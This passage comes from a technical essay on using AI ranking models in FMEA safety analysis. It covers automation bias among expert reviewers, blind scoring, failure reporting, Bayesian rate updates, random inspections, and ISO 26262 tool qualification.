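| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

A wrong severity rating is most like the last kind, because the reviewer has to understand the failure to see that the number is wrong. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference, and neither did showing participants three wrong suggestions at the start. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more mistakes, though fewer than half of all participants had answered the survey about their attitudes. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made without that help.

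Engineers who review their own products may well be more careful than people doing a short online task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave 28 pathology specialists, most with over 15 years of experience, the realistic task of estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the specialists repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on the screen. The AI was accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that a common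 genetic test requires.

In 67 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, a specialist crossed that line to agree with the AI. The change was from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. Some of the 38 changes might have occurred anyway, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice and no group repeated the task without AI. The specialists' average error still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds per image. AI support in an FMEA could likewise make ratings more accurate on average while introducing some wrong priorities, because a small change in a rating can move a failure mode to another priority.

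Rosbach and colleagues also measured how much the AI's estimate influenced the specialists' final estimates. The final estimate was roughly 0.55 times the specialist's own earlier estimate plus 0.44 times the AI's. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less. Time pressure did not make right-to-wrong changes more frequent, but it increased the average error in those cases from 19 to 28 percentage points.

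If engineers gave a model's severity ratings a similar weight, an engineer who would have rated a failure mode 9 without the model, but saw a suggested rating of 5, would end up at about 7. The failure mode would then not get the separate review required for every 9 and 10.

### Four ways to combine an engineer and a model

Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that AI's effect on a safety analysis depends on who works first and who sees whose results. The paper compares four arrangements by the share of all hazards each would find. Siddique calculates these shares using formulas with plausible parameters, and nobody has measured the shares in engineering teams. An engineer alone is assumed to find 85% of the hazards, and the model alone finds 65%.

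| Arrangement | Who does what | Siddique's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | The model drafts the analysis and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Independent analysis | Three engineers and the model work separately, and a lead analyst merges the results | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | The engineer does the analysis, and the model only formats it and checks references to standards | 84% |
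| Human-initiated exploration | The engineer finishes an analysis, and the model then looks for gaps | 90% |

For serial dependency, Siddique multiplies several losses. The model's draft narrows what the engineer thinks of (a factor of 0.8). The engineer spends most of the review checking the draft, with only 30% of the effort left for finding new hazards (0.3). The engineer also drops some findings because the model didn't have them (0.7), and managers cut the time for the work (0.6). An engineer who would have found 85% of the hazards now finds only

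0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 85% ≈ 9%

of the ones that the model missed. The total is 65% + 35% × 0.09 ≈ 68%.

When the engineer goes first, they record 85% of the hazards. The model would find 65% of the rest, but Siddique reduces that share by 30% because the model follows the engineer's way of dividing up the system, and by a further 30% because the engineer rejects some of its suggestions. The combined total is 85% + 15% × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 90%.

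The comparison isn't quite fair, because it cuts the engineer's time only under serial dependency, although Siddique says that managers may also cut the time for an engineer who goes first. Putting the same time into both formulas gives a different picture:

| Time for the engineer's work | Model drafts first | Engineer analyses first |
|---|---|---|
| Full time | 70% | 90% |
| 40% less | 68% | 67% |

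Working first helps only if the engineer has enough time to do the analysis properly. A firm that introduces a model to save time and then shortens the analysis could lose the whole benefit.

Two other figures in the paper need correcting. Siddique states that serial dependency is at least as good as an engineer alone once the model finds 74% of the hazards, but the paper's formula gives 84%. The 88% for independent analysis depends almost entirely on the assumption that everyone shares a blind spot hiding 12% of the hazards. With one engineer instead of three, the formula for independent analysis gives 84%, less than the 85% the engineer would find alone. This can't be right, because adding the model's findings to the engineer's can't shorten the list.

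The formulas therefore help in reasoning about the order of work but do not forecast results. They also concern finding hazards, whereas ranking hazards requires rating them. The pathology experiment supports the most important point for ratings, that experts shift their judgments towards a model's number when they see it.

### Scoring before seeing the model's score

Together these results suggest a simple order of review:

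1. Each engineer rates the failure mode alone, without seeing the model's ratings, last year's ratings or those of colleagues.
2. The software locks these ratings and then shows the model's.
3. The team discusses every large difference, and every case in which either the model or an engineer gave a severity of 9 or 10.
4. The worksheet keeps the engineers' first ratings, the model's rating, the final rating and the reason for any change.

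Some teams already use parts of independent review. The physicists in Rangel's study each rated the failure modes alone before discussing them, and the radiotherapy team in Nair's study agreed on its ratings without consulting the language models' ratings.

The last step is essential because scoring first doesn't stop people from changing their minds. The specialists in Rosbach's study had all made their own estimates first, but their final estimates still moved almost halfway to the AI's. A worksheet that records only the final rating loses the engineer's original judgement. With both ratings, the firm can measure how far its engineers disagreed with the model before they saw its rating, and it can retrain the model on ratings that the model did not influence.

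Blind scoring takes time, which many firms wanted the model to save. A firm that handles 1,500 claims a year, about as many as CLAAS, could have engineers score a random tenth of them blind. That would be enough to estimate how well the model rates common defects. The firm would learn little about the worst ones, because if two claims a year have severity 9, a random tenth has an 81% chance of containing neither. The firm should also send every claim that mentions an injury, a fire or a loss of control to an engineer first, and choose those claims by a rule that doesn't use the model's score.

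The record also has to show which model gave the rating. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA, a hazard analysis method, to AI tools for safety analysis. STPA looks for unsafe interactions and missing controls instead of broken parts. The hazards it found include an unlogged call to a language model, results from different model versions that appear to belong together, instructions to the model that change between runs, a report released with unresolved errors, and a system description altered to steer the result. An auditor can check for all of these if the software stores the model version, the instructions and the exact input with each rating.

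Without such a record, an auditor has little evidence of how the team did the analysis. Siddique notes that "Two FMEA tables can look identical on paper" even when engineers thought one through and merely accepted the other from a model. Siddique suggests that assessors ask which arrangement the team used for each part of the analysis, whether the model was good enough for that arrangement, and how much of the content is lightly edited model output.

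### When every reviewer shares the same error

Blind scoring shows where raters disagree, but it can't reveal an error they all make. An auditor with the same background as the engineers shares their bias, and a model trained on the engineers' past scores reproduces it, so comparing the three sets of ratings won't reveal it. If all three rate a software fault 5 when it deserves an 8, the record will show only that they agree.

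Even I3, the strictest degree of independence in ISO 26262, doesn't prevent a reviewer from sharing the analysts' assumptions. An I3 reviewer has different managers and a different budget, but may have studied the same textbooks, worked on the same products and learned to rate from the same old worksheets. The two departments may also use the same language model. A reviewer from another profession is more likely to disagree in a useful way, as the differences between physicists and radiation therapists suggest. For a car door, that reviewer could be a repair mechanic or a doctor who treats crushed hands.

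Auditors too can adopt errors from the worksheet if they read it before forming an opinion. They can guard against this as the engineers do, by rating a sample of failure modes before looking at the team's ratings.

Audits that only check whether the form is complete are the weakest, since a language model can fill in every box convincingly. They also can't find a missing row. An auditor could have checked every line of the two hospital worksheets on antibiotics without learning that both teams had forgotten to list omitted doses. It would help if auditors wrote down the five or ten failures that worry them most before opening the worksheet, then checked whether it included them.

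A firm can test its audits by planting errors. It could change twenty ratings in a copy of a worksheet, some by swapping digits and some by giving a dangerous failure a plausible but understated severity, and count how many the auditor finds. If the results resembled those of Beck and colleagues, the auditor would find most of the swapped digits and miss most of the understated severities. The firm can't plant errors that everyone there believes are correct, so to find those it needs evidence that doesn't come from its own experts, such as records of real failures.

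## Testing the model against field failures and controlling its use

Most engineering firms already collect reports of real failures. They can use these reports to correct the worksheet and to test the model that ranks its failure modes.

### From a failure report to a corrected rating

A failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS) is a procedure for recording each failure, finding its cause and confirming that the remedy worked. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a reliability handbook from 1998, divides it into fourteen steps. If a car window stopped halfway during a test, the steps would be:

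1. A tester notices the failure.
2. The tester records the place, time, symptoms and conditions, and the part, serial and model numbers.
3. Somebody repeats the test to confirm the failure.
4. A technician traces it to the smallest part that the workshop can replace, here the motor.
5. The technician fits a working motor and checks that the window now closes.
6. The technician tests the suspect motor to make sure that it is faulty.
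7. An analyst opens the motor and finds a bent brush holder.
8. The analyst searches the records for similar failures.
9. The analyst establishes the root cause, such as a worn tool at the supplier.
10. A team from several departments chooses a corrective action.
11. The team applies it to the test car.
12. The team tests the car again.
13. The team decides whether the action worked.
14. If it did, the factory applies it to every car.

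This order protects against one of the Goodhart effects described earlier, in which a team can lower an FMEA rating as soon as somebody writes down a new control. In a FRACAS, the team has to test the remedy first, and a second person can check the result. NASA's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval* describes a Jet Propulsion Laboratory practice in which reliability specialists must approve each report before it closes. They check that the analysis addresses the problem and its effect on other items, that the team has carried out the corrective action, and that the item has passed the test it failed.

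The Department of Defense also wants firms to investigate every failure, however rare or minor it seems. If firms studied only some failures, they would choose them using the old ranking. In practice, analysts have a queue and take urgent cases first. If they use the ranking model to order that queue, the failures they study again depend on the ranking.

Failure reports can correct an occurrence rating only if they include a measure of use. Ten failures in 1,000 hours is a much worse record than ten in 100,000. An older military handbook, the Department of Defense's *Failure Reporting Analysis and Corrective Action Taken* (1995), therefore requires each report to give the item's operating time when it failed. The report must also include what the built-in test equipment indicated, which helps check the detection rating. If the equipment gave no warning in 12 of 15 failures, a detection rating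 of 2 can't be right.

The same comparison works for human inspectors. Suppose the window factory has lowered the detection rating for crooked seals to 3 because it now has a better description of the inspection. Over three months, inspectors catch 12 crooked seals, and customers bring in another 28. The factory should raise the rating again, because the inspection caught at most 12 out of 40, or 30%, and probably less, since some owners never complain.

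Some detection scales make this easier. *Risk Priority Number* (Hayes, Cohen and Ferguson, 2014) describes a scale for software defects in weapon systems, where 1 means the system gives an explicit warning or crashes and 5 means nobody can detect the problem in normal operation. Anyone with the failure report can check such a rating.

Field reports are less useful for rating severity. A pinch sensor might fail fifty times without hurting anyone because no hand was in the way, and those outcomes would not justify a lower severity rating. Reports can also reveal failure modes missing from the worksheet, like the omitted doses in Shebl's hospital study. Somebody should match each report to a failure mode on the worksheet and add a new one if none fits.

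### How good the records are

The Department of Defense considers a firm's own failure reporting system (FRACAS) and its reliability tests the most useful sources of failure data. It trusts field data less because they are usually incomplete. For example, the military's maintenance databases were used mainly to manage maintenance, so analysts couldn't assess reliability from them alone. But tests can't fully reproduce what customers do with a product, so a firm needs both test and field data.

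Even a large organisation with a strong interest in safety can have poor records. After the *Challenger* accident, NASA set out to give Space Shuttle managers accurate data on problems and trends. Korsmeyer and Schreiner's *Assessment of the NASA Space Shuttle Program's problem reporting and corrective action* reports that a review team in 2000 found the data spread across separate databases and paper files at several sites. Staff took less care over entries that only the central office needed, and sometimes filled them in wrongly because they didn't know what the entries were for. Analysts had to filter or correct the data before they could study trends.

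The reports that reached managers were nevertheless good, because experts had added information from their own files and memories, so managers believed the databases were better than they were. Korsmeyer and Schreiner concluded that the systems could not support risk assessment for the whole programme. A model trained directly on records like these would lack the experts' corrections.

Failure records can also contain the old ranking. According to NASA, the problem-reporting system at the Kennedy Space Center gave each report a criticality code from an FMEA, based on the part number. Such a code helps staff find urgent reports, but anyone who trains or tests a ranking model on these records should remove it, because otherwise the model can do well by copying it.

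### Updating a failure rate

A few failures are not enough to replace an expert's estimate entirely, and Bayesian updating offers a way to combine the two. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes what the experts believed before they had the data. For a failure that occurs at a constant rate λ, a convenient prior is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/*b*. One can think of it as the memory of *a* failures in *b* units of use. The National Academies' *Technical Details on Combining Information in Estimation* gives the rule for a vehicle's failure mode. After *n* failures in *t* miles, the new parameters are *a* + *n* and *b* + *t*, so the updated mean is

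(*a* + *n*)/(*b* + *t*).

Suppose the factory's engineers expect one bent brush holder per 1,000 car-years, where a car-year is one car in use for one year. They are not very sure, so they give this estimate only as much weight as data showing 2 failures in 2,000 car-years. The cars then have 9 failures in the first 3,000 car-years.

| | Failures | Car-years | Rate per 1,000 car-years | 95% interval |
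|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' prior | 2 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 to 2.8 |
| Field data | 9 | 3,000 | 3.0 | – |
| Updated estimate | 11 | 5,000 | 2.2 | 1.1 to 3.7 |

The updated rate is more than twice the original estimate. The occurrence rating rises from 5 to 6 if the firm's scale sets the boundary between them at 2 per 1,000.

The result depends on how much weight the experts' opinion gets. If the engineers had been very confident and had treated their opinion as equivalent to 100 failures in 100,000 car-years, the same nine failures would have moved the estimate only from 1.0 to 1.06. Agreement within a team can easily make its members too confident, and then a shared bias survives years of contrary data. A ranking model's prediction can also serve as a prior, but it should get no more weight than its past accuracy justifies.

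Missing reports also make the estimated rate too low. If only half of the failures reach the database, 3,000 car-years of reports are equivalent to 1,500 with complete reporting. The updated rate is then 11 failures in 3,500 car-years, or 3.1 per 1,000. After a design change, the factory should start a new count.

### Random inspection of low-ranked failure modes

None of this helps with failure modes that nobody inspects and customers don't notice. The simplest protection is to reserve a fixed share of inspections, perhaps a tenth, for low-ranked failure modes chosen at random. The share has to be fixed because, when a factory is busy, it first drops the inspections that seldom find anything.

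Doors have to be chosen for inspection at random so that the choice doesn't depend on anything the database omits, such as the sound of a motor, which could influence an experienced inspector. Random selection also gives each door a known chance of inspection, which makes it possible to correct the totals.

If a door has a chance *p* of inspection, each defect found on such a door should count as 1/*p* defects. A defective door then adds 1/*p* to the total with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which averages to *p* × 1/*p* = 1 whatever the value of *p*. Using the ranking to choose doors for inspection therefore no longer biases the estimated total.

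Suppose the factory makes 10,000 doors and a model flags 1,000 as risky. Inspectors check all the flagged doors and a random 5% of the rest.

| Doors | Made | Inspected | Defects found | Weight of each defect | Estimated defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 450 | 9 | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,450 | 89 | – | 260 |

The model appears to have flagged 90% of the defective doors by the raw counts (80 out of 89), but only 31% by the weighted counts (80 out of 260). The factory could not have found this out without the random inspections. The model is still useful, since flagged doors are four times as likely to have a defect. The factory can use the same weights when it retrains the model, so that each randomly inspected door counts twenty times.

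Weighting makes the estimate correct on average but doesn't make it precise. With only nine defects in the random sample, the true number of defects among unflagged doors could plausibly be from about 80 to 340. Very small chances of inspection make the estimate even less stable, because at *p* = 0.1% each defect found counts as a thousand. Doors with *p* = 0 are never inspected, so weighting can't account for their defects.

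### What clean inspections can rule out

Inspectors will often find nothing when they check a low-ranked failure mode. How reassuring this is depends on the number of checks. If a defect affects a share *p* of all units, the chance that *n* randomly chosen units are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

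| Clean units in a row | Defect rates that the result excludes |
|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | Above about one in a million |

Finding no defects in 300 doors is therefore good evidence that the defect is not common, but the rate could still be one in 200. The bound also assumes that inspectors catch every defect. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

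The formula also helps in planning the random inspections. If the factory reserves 100 checks a month for 50 low-ranked failure modes and each check covers only one, each failure mode gets about 24 checks a year. Finding no cases of a failure mode in that year would rule out only rates above 12%. If inspectors instead pick 100 doors a month at random and look for all 50 failure modes on each, every failure mode gets 1,200 checks a year and the limit falls to 0.25%. This takes longer per door but far less than fifty times as long, because much of the work is pulling the door off the line and opening it.

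Even one failure in 10,000 may be far too many if it could kill someone, and no factory can wait for millions of failure-free units. Severe, rare failure modes therefore need physical analysis and testing as well. One option is to break a rare accident into more frequent events. Suppose that a new connector leaves at most one sensor in 1,000 unplugged, and that the test station misses at most one unplugged sensor in 1,000. A door with an unplugged sensor then reaches a customer at most about once in a million doors. The factory can support the first figure by checking roughly 3,000 normal doors and finding no unplugged sensors, and the second by running roughly 3,000 tests on deliberately unplugged sensors and missing none.

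The multiplication works only if the two events are independent. If a hurried night shift both forgets connectors and switches off the test station, faulty doors will be much more common than one in a million. Fault tree analysis is a good way to look for such common causes. It starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it.

Some dangerous faults involve no broken part. The Department of Defense describes a method called sneak analysis, which looks for unintended paths in circuits and software. In the code for one military aircraft, a programmer had swapped two tests, so one set of instructions could never run. The developers noticed only when they tested the complete system, although a simple diagram of the code makes the mistake obvious. A model trained on failure records would have had no record of this fault to learn from until it caused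 a failure.

### A test on later failures

The usual test of a ranking model compares its rankings with expert scores that the developers kept out of training. A better test compares them with later failures. The firm trains the model on data up to a certain date, freezes it, has it rank the failure modes of products in use, and then waits to see which modes cause trouble. A firm with old records can run this test without waiting by setting the cutoff date to, say, three years ago.

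A random split of the same records is a weaker test. If a bad batch of motors leads to forty similar claims, some will end up in the training data and some in the test data, and the model will seem to predict a problem it has already learned. A general language model's training text may also include recall notices or accident reports, so the model should be tested on failures that became public only after its training data ended.

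The main result should be the share of severe failure modes that the model missed. A failure mode can count as missed if the model ranked it below the threshold at which the firm acts. The firm has to set that threshold and define "severe" before it sees the results. Engineers who don't know the model's ranking should classify the later failures.

Severe failures are scarce, so the 3/*n* bound applies here too. If a model misses none of 20 severe failure modes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. With 60, the limit is about 5%. A firm may have to combine several years, plants or product lines to get that many, and should add serious faults found through tests or near misses.

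An overall figure can hide a weak spot, so the firm should also report results for each class of failure. In this invented example, the model looks tolerable until the classes are separate:

| Class | Severe failure modes | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Software | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 12 | 12% |

Other useful divisions are new and old designs, different suppliers, and failures that begin with a worker's mistake, because label bias or a lack of examples is most likely there.

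A firm can't reliably measure a model's false alarm rate from later failures, because the firm probably acted on the failure modes that ranked high. Misses are easier to count because the firm left those failure modes alone, but it still needs random inspections to find misses that nobody reports. The firm should also compare the model with a simple method, such as ranking by severity alone. If both methods lead to the same number of actions and miss the same number of severe failures, the model's only advantage is speed.

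A car-maker may have to wait years for field failures to show how a new window motor ages, and by then it will have replaced the ranking model several times. Testing the model on old products can be quicker because their failures are already known, but good results on them are weaker evidence that the model will correctly rank the failure modes of a design with new technology.

### Version control and drift

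Field tests are slow, so a fixed reference set helps the firm check the model between them. The set might contain 200 failure modes whose descriptions never change, including some that later caused serious harm. The firm rescores the whole set after every change to the model, the prompt, the rating scale or the library of examples the software uses. It compares the new scores with the old ones line by line, because an unchanged average can hide one severity score that rose by three points and another that fell by three.

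The set should include cases that target known weaknesses. Pairs of entries could describe the same control, once in plain words and once in flattering ones, and some entries could have blank fields. A language model may give different ratings to the same text on different runs, so the firm should score each entry several times. A sensible rule is to block any change that moves a severe failure mode below the action line until an engineer has found out why.

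Developers who adjust a prompt until the results on the reference set look right are optimising for that set, so Goodhart's law applies to the test as well. A second set that the developers never see gives some protection. The firm can replace part of the second set each year and keep the reference set unchanged for comparison.

Version control means storing everything that could affect a rating, so that the firm can reproduce an old result or return to an earlier version. This is difficult with a language model hosted by another company, because the provider can update or withdraw it. If the provider offers a fixed version, the firm should use it and run any replacement alongside it on new worksheets for a while before switching.

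The reference set also helps to locate the cause when scores drift:

| Reference set | New worksheets | Field failures | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores change | Scores change | No change | The model, prompt or settings changed |
| No change | Scores fall | No change | Engineers describe the same controls more favourably |
| No change | Scores fall | Fewer failures | The product became safer |
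| No change | No change | More failures | Something changed that the model doesn't receive as an input |

The random inspections give an early estimate of field failures. If the factory normally finds about 9 defects in 450 randomly chosen doors a month, chance alone would produce 18 or more in only about one month in 200. A count that high is a good reason to stop relying on the ranking until someone has explained the count.

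### Tool qualification under ISO 26262

Car-makers already have a formal procedure for deciding how far to trust software that they use in safety work. Part 8 of ISO 26262 classifies a tool by two questions. Tool impact (TI) concerns whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce a safety-related error or leave one undetected. If it couldn't, the tool is TI1, and otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection (TD) concerns the chance that somebody or something would prevent or catch the malfunction. TD1 stands for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for anything lower. Together they determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

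| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Despite the name, a high level means that the firm has more to prove. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. The classification applies to a particular use, so the same ranking model could end up at every level:

| Use of the ranking model | Plausible class | Level |
|---|---|---|
| It suggests a layout for a finished worksheet and can't alter the entries | TI1 | TCL1 |
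| Engineers rate every failure mode first, then compare their ratings with the model's | TI2, TD2 | TCL2 |
| An engineer looks over the model's ratings and approves them | TI2, TD3 | TCL3 |

A person checks every rating in the last use, but Beck's experiment on automation bias gives little support for claiming TD1 on that basis. Blind scoring justifies a better class, but hardly TD1, because engineers and a model trained on their scores may make the same mistake.

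For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard offers four ways to qualify the tool: experience from earlier use, an assessment of how its developers worked, validation by testing, and development according to a safety standard. For ASIL D, it recommends the last two most strongly. A firm that rents a general language model usually can't show that the provider followed a safety standard, so it has to rely mostly on validation. Experience from earlier use counts only for the same version, so it helps little when versions change every few months.

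A firm can validate a compiler by comparing its output with a known correct result, but a ranking model has no such result for most failure modes. The closest equivalents are the test on later failures and the reference set. A model used in a HARA also helps set the ASIL, which affects how strictly the firm must qualify the model. If the model underrates hazards, the firm could end up qualifying it less strictly than it should. The firm can prevent this by assuming ASIL D for any tool that influences the ASIL.

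### Standards for AI in functional safety

Part 8 predates the use of language models in this work, and newer documents fill the gap only partly. The broadest published one is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that engineers use to design and develop safety functions. A ranking model belongs to the third group. As a technical report, it describes methods and risk factors but sets no requirements.

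ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers AI systems in the vehicle and expressly gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods.

The planned successor to the technical report is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in three parts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements and cover AI used to design, develop and verify safety-related functions. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. In March 2026, Siddique cited Part 1 as a committee draft with an annex on AI-based software tools. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which lists no later stage. Committee drafts can still change considerably,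 so a firm can prepare for the specification but shouldn't yet base a safety case on its wording.

### Whether qualifying the tool is enough

Siddique argues that even a good qualification scheme for AI tools would address the wrong problem. Existing schemes classify outputs as correct or incorrect and rate a tool by whether someone would catch an incorrect one. But every item in a list of hazards can be correct, and the list can still make an engineer less likely to think of what is missing. The analysis is then worse than it would have been without the tool, even though the tool has not malfunctioned in the usual sense.

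How serious a failure is also depends on where people use the product. In Siddique's example, a robot arm that moves unexpectedly is a minor hazard in a supervised factory cell, a serious one in a rehabilitation clinic and a critical one in the home of somebody with dementia. A tool that passed its tests on factory robots could be unsuitable for the other two settings. Siddique therefore wants assessors to qualify the whole workflow, including who works first and how much time the engineers have.

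A defender of tool qualification can reply that ISO 26262 already accounts for part of the workflow. The tool error detection class depends on the checks around the tool, so the same ranking model can be TCL2 in one department and TCL3 in another. A firm can also define an omitted hazard as a malfunction and test for it. Nobody yet has the measurements that workflow qualification would need. Siddique's own rule for when a model may draft first depends on the share of hazards the model finds, so an assessor would still have to test the tool.

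The reply is a convincing defence of testing the tool, but it doesn't answer the main objection. A test of the model alone can't show whether engineers search less thoroughly once they have its draft. A firm could measure this with an old product whose later failures it knows. Two groups of engineers would analyse the original design for the same amount of time, one with the model's draft and one without it. The firm would count how many of the later failures each group had listed. The engineers must not remember the failures, and the model must not have learned about them in training, which probably rules out any product with a famous recall.
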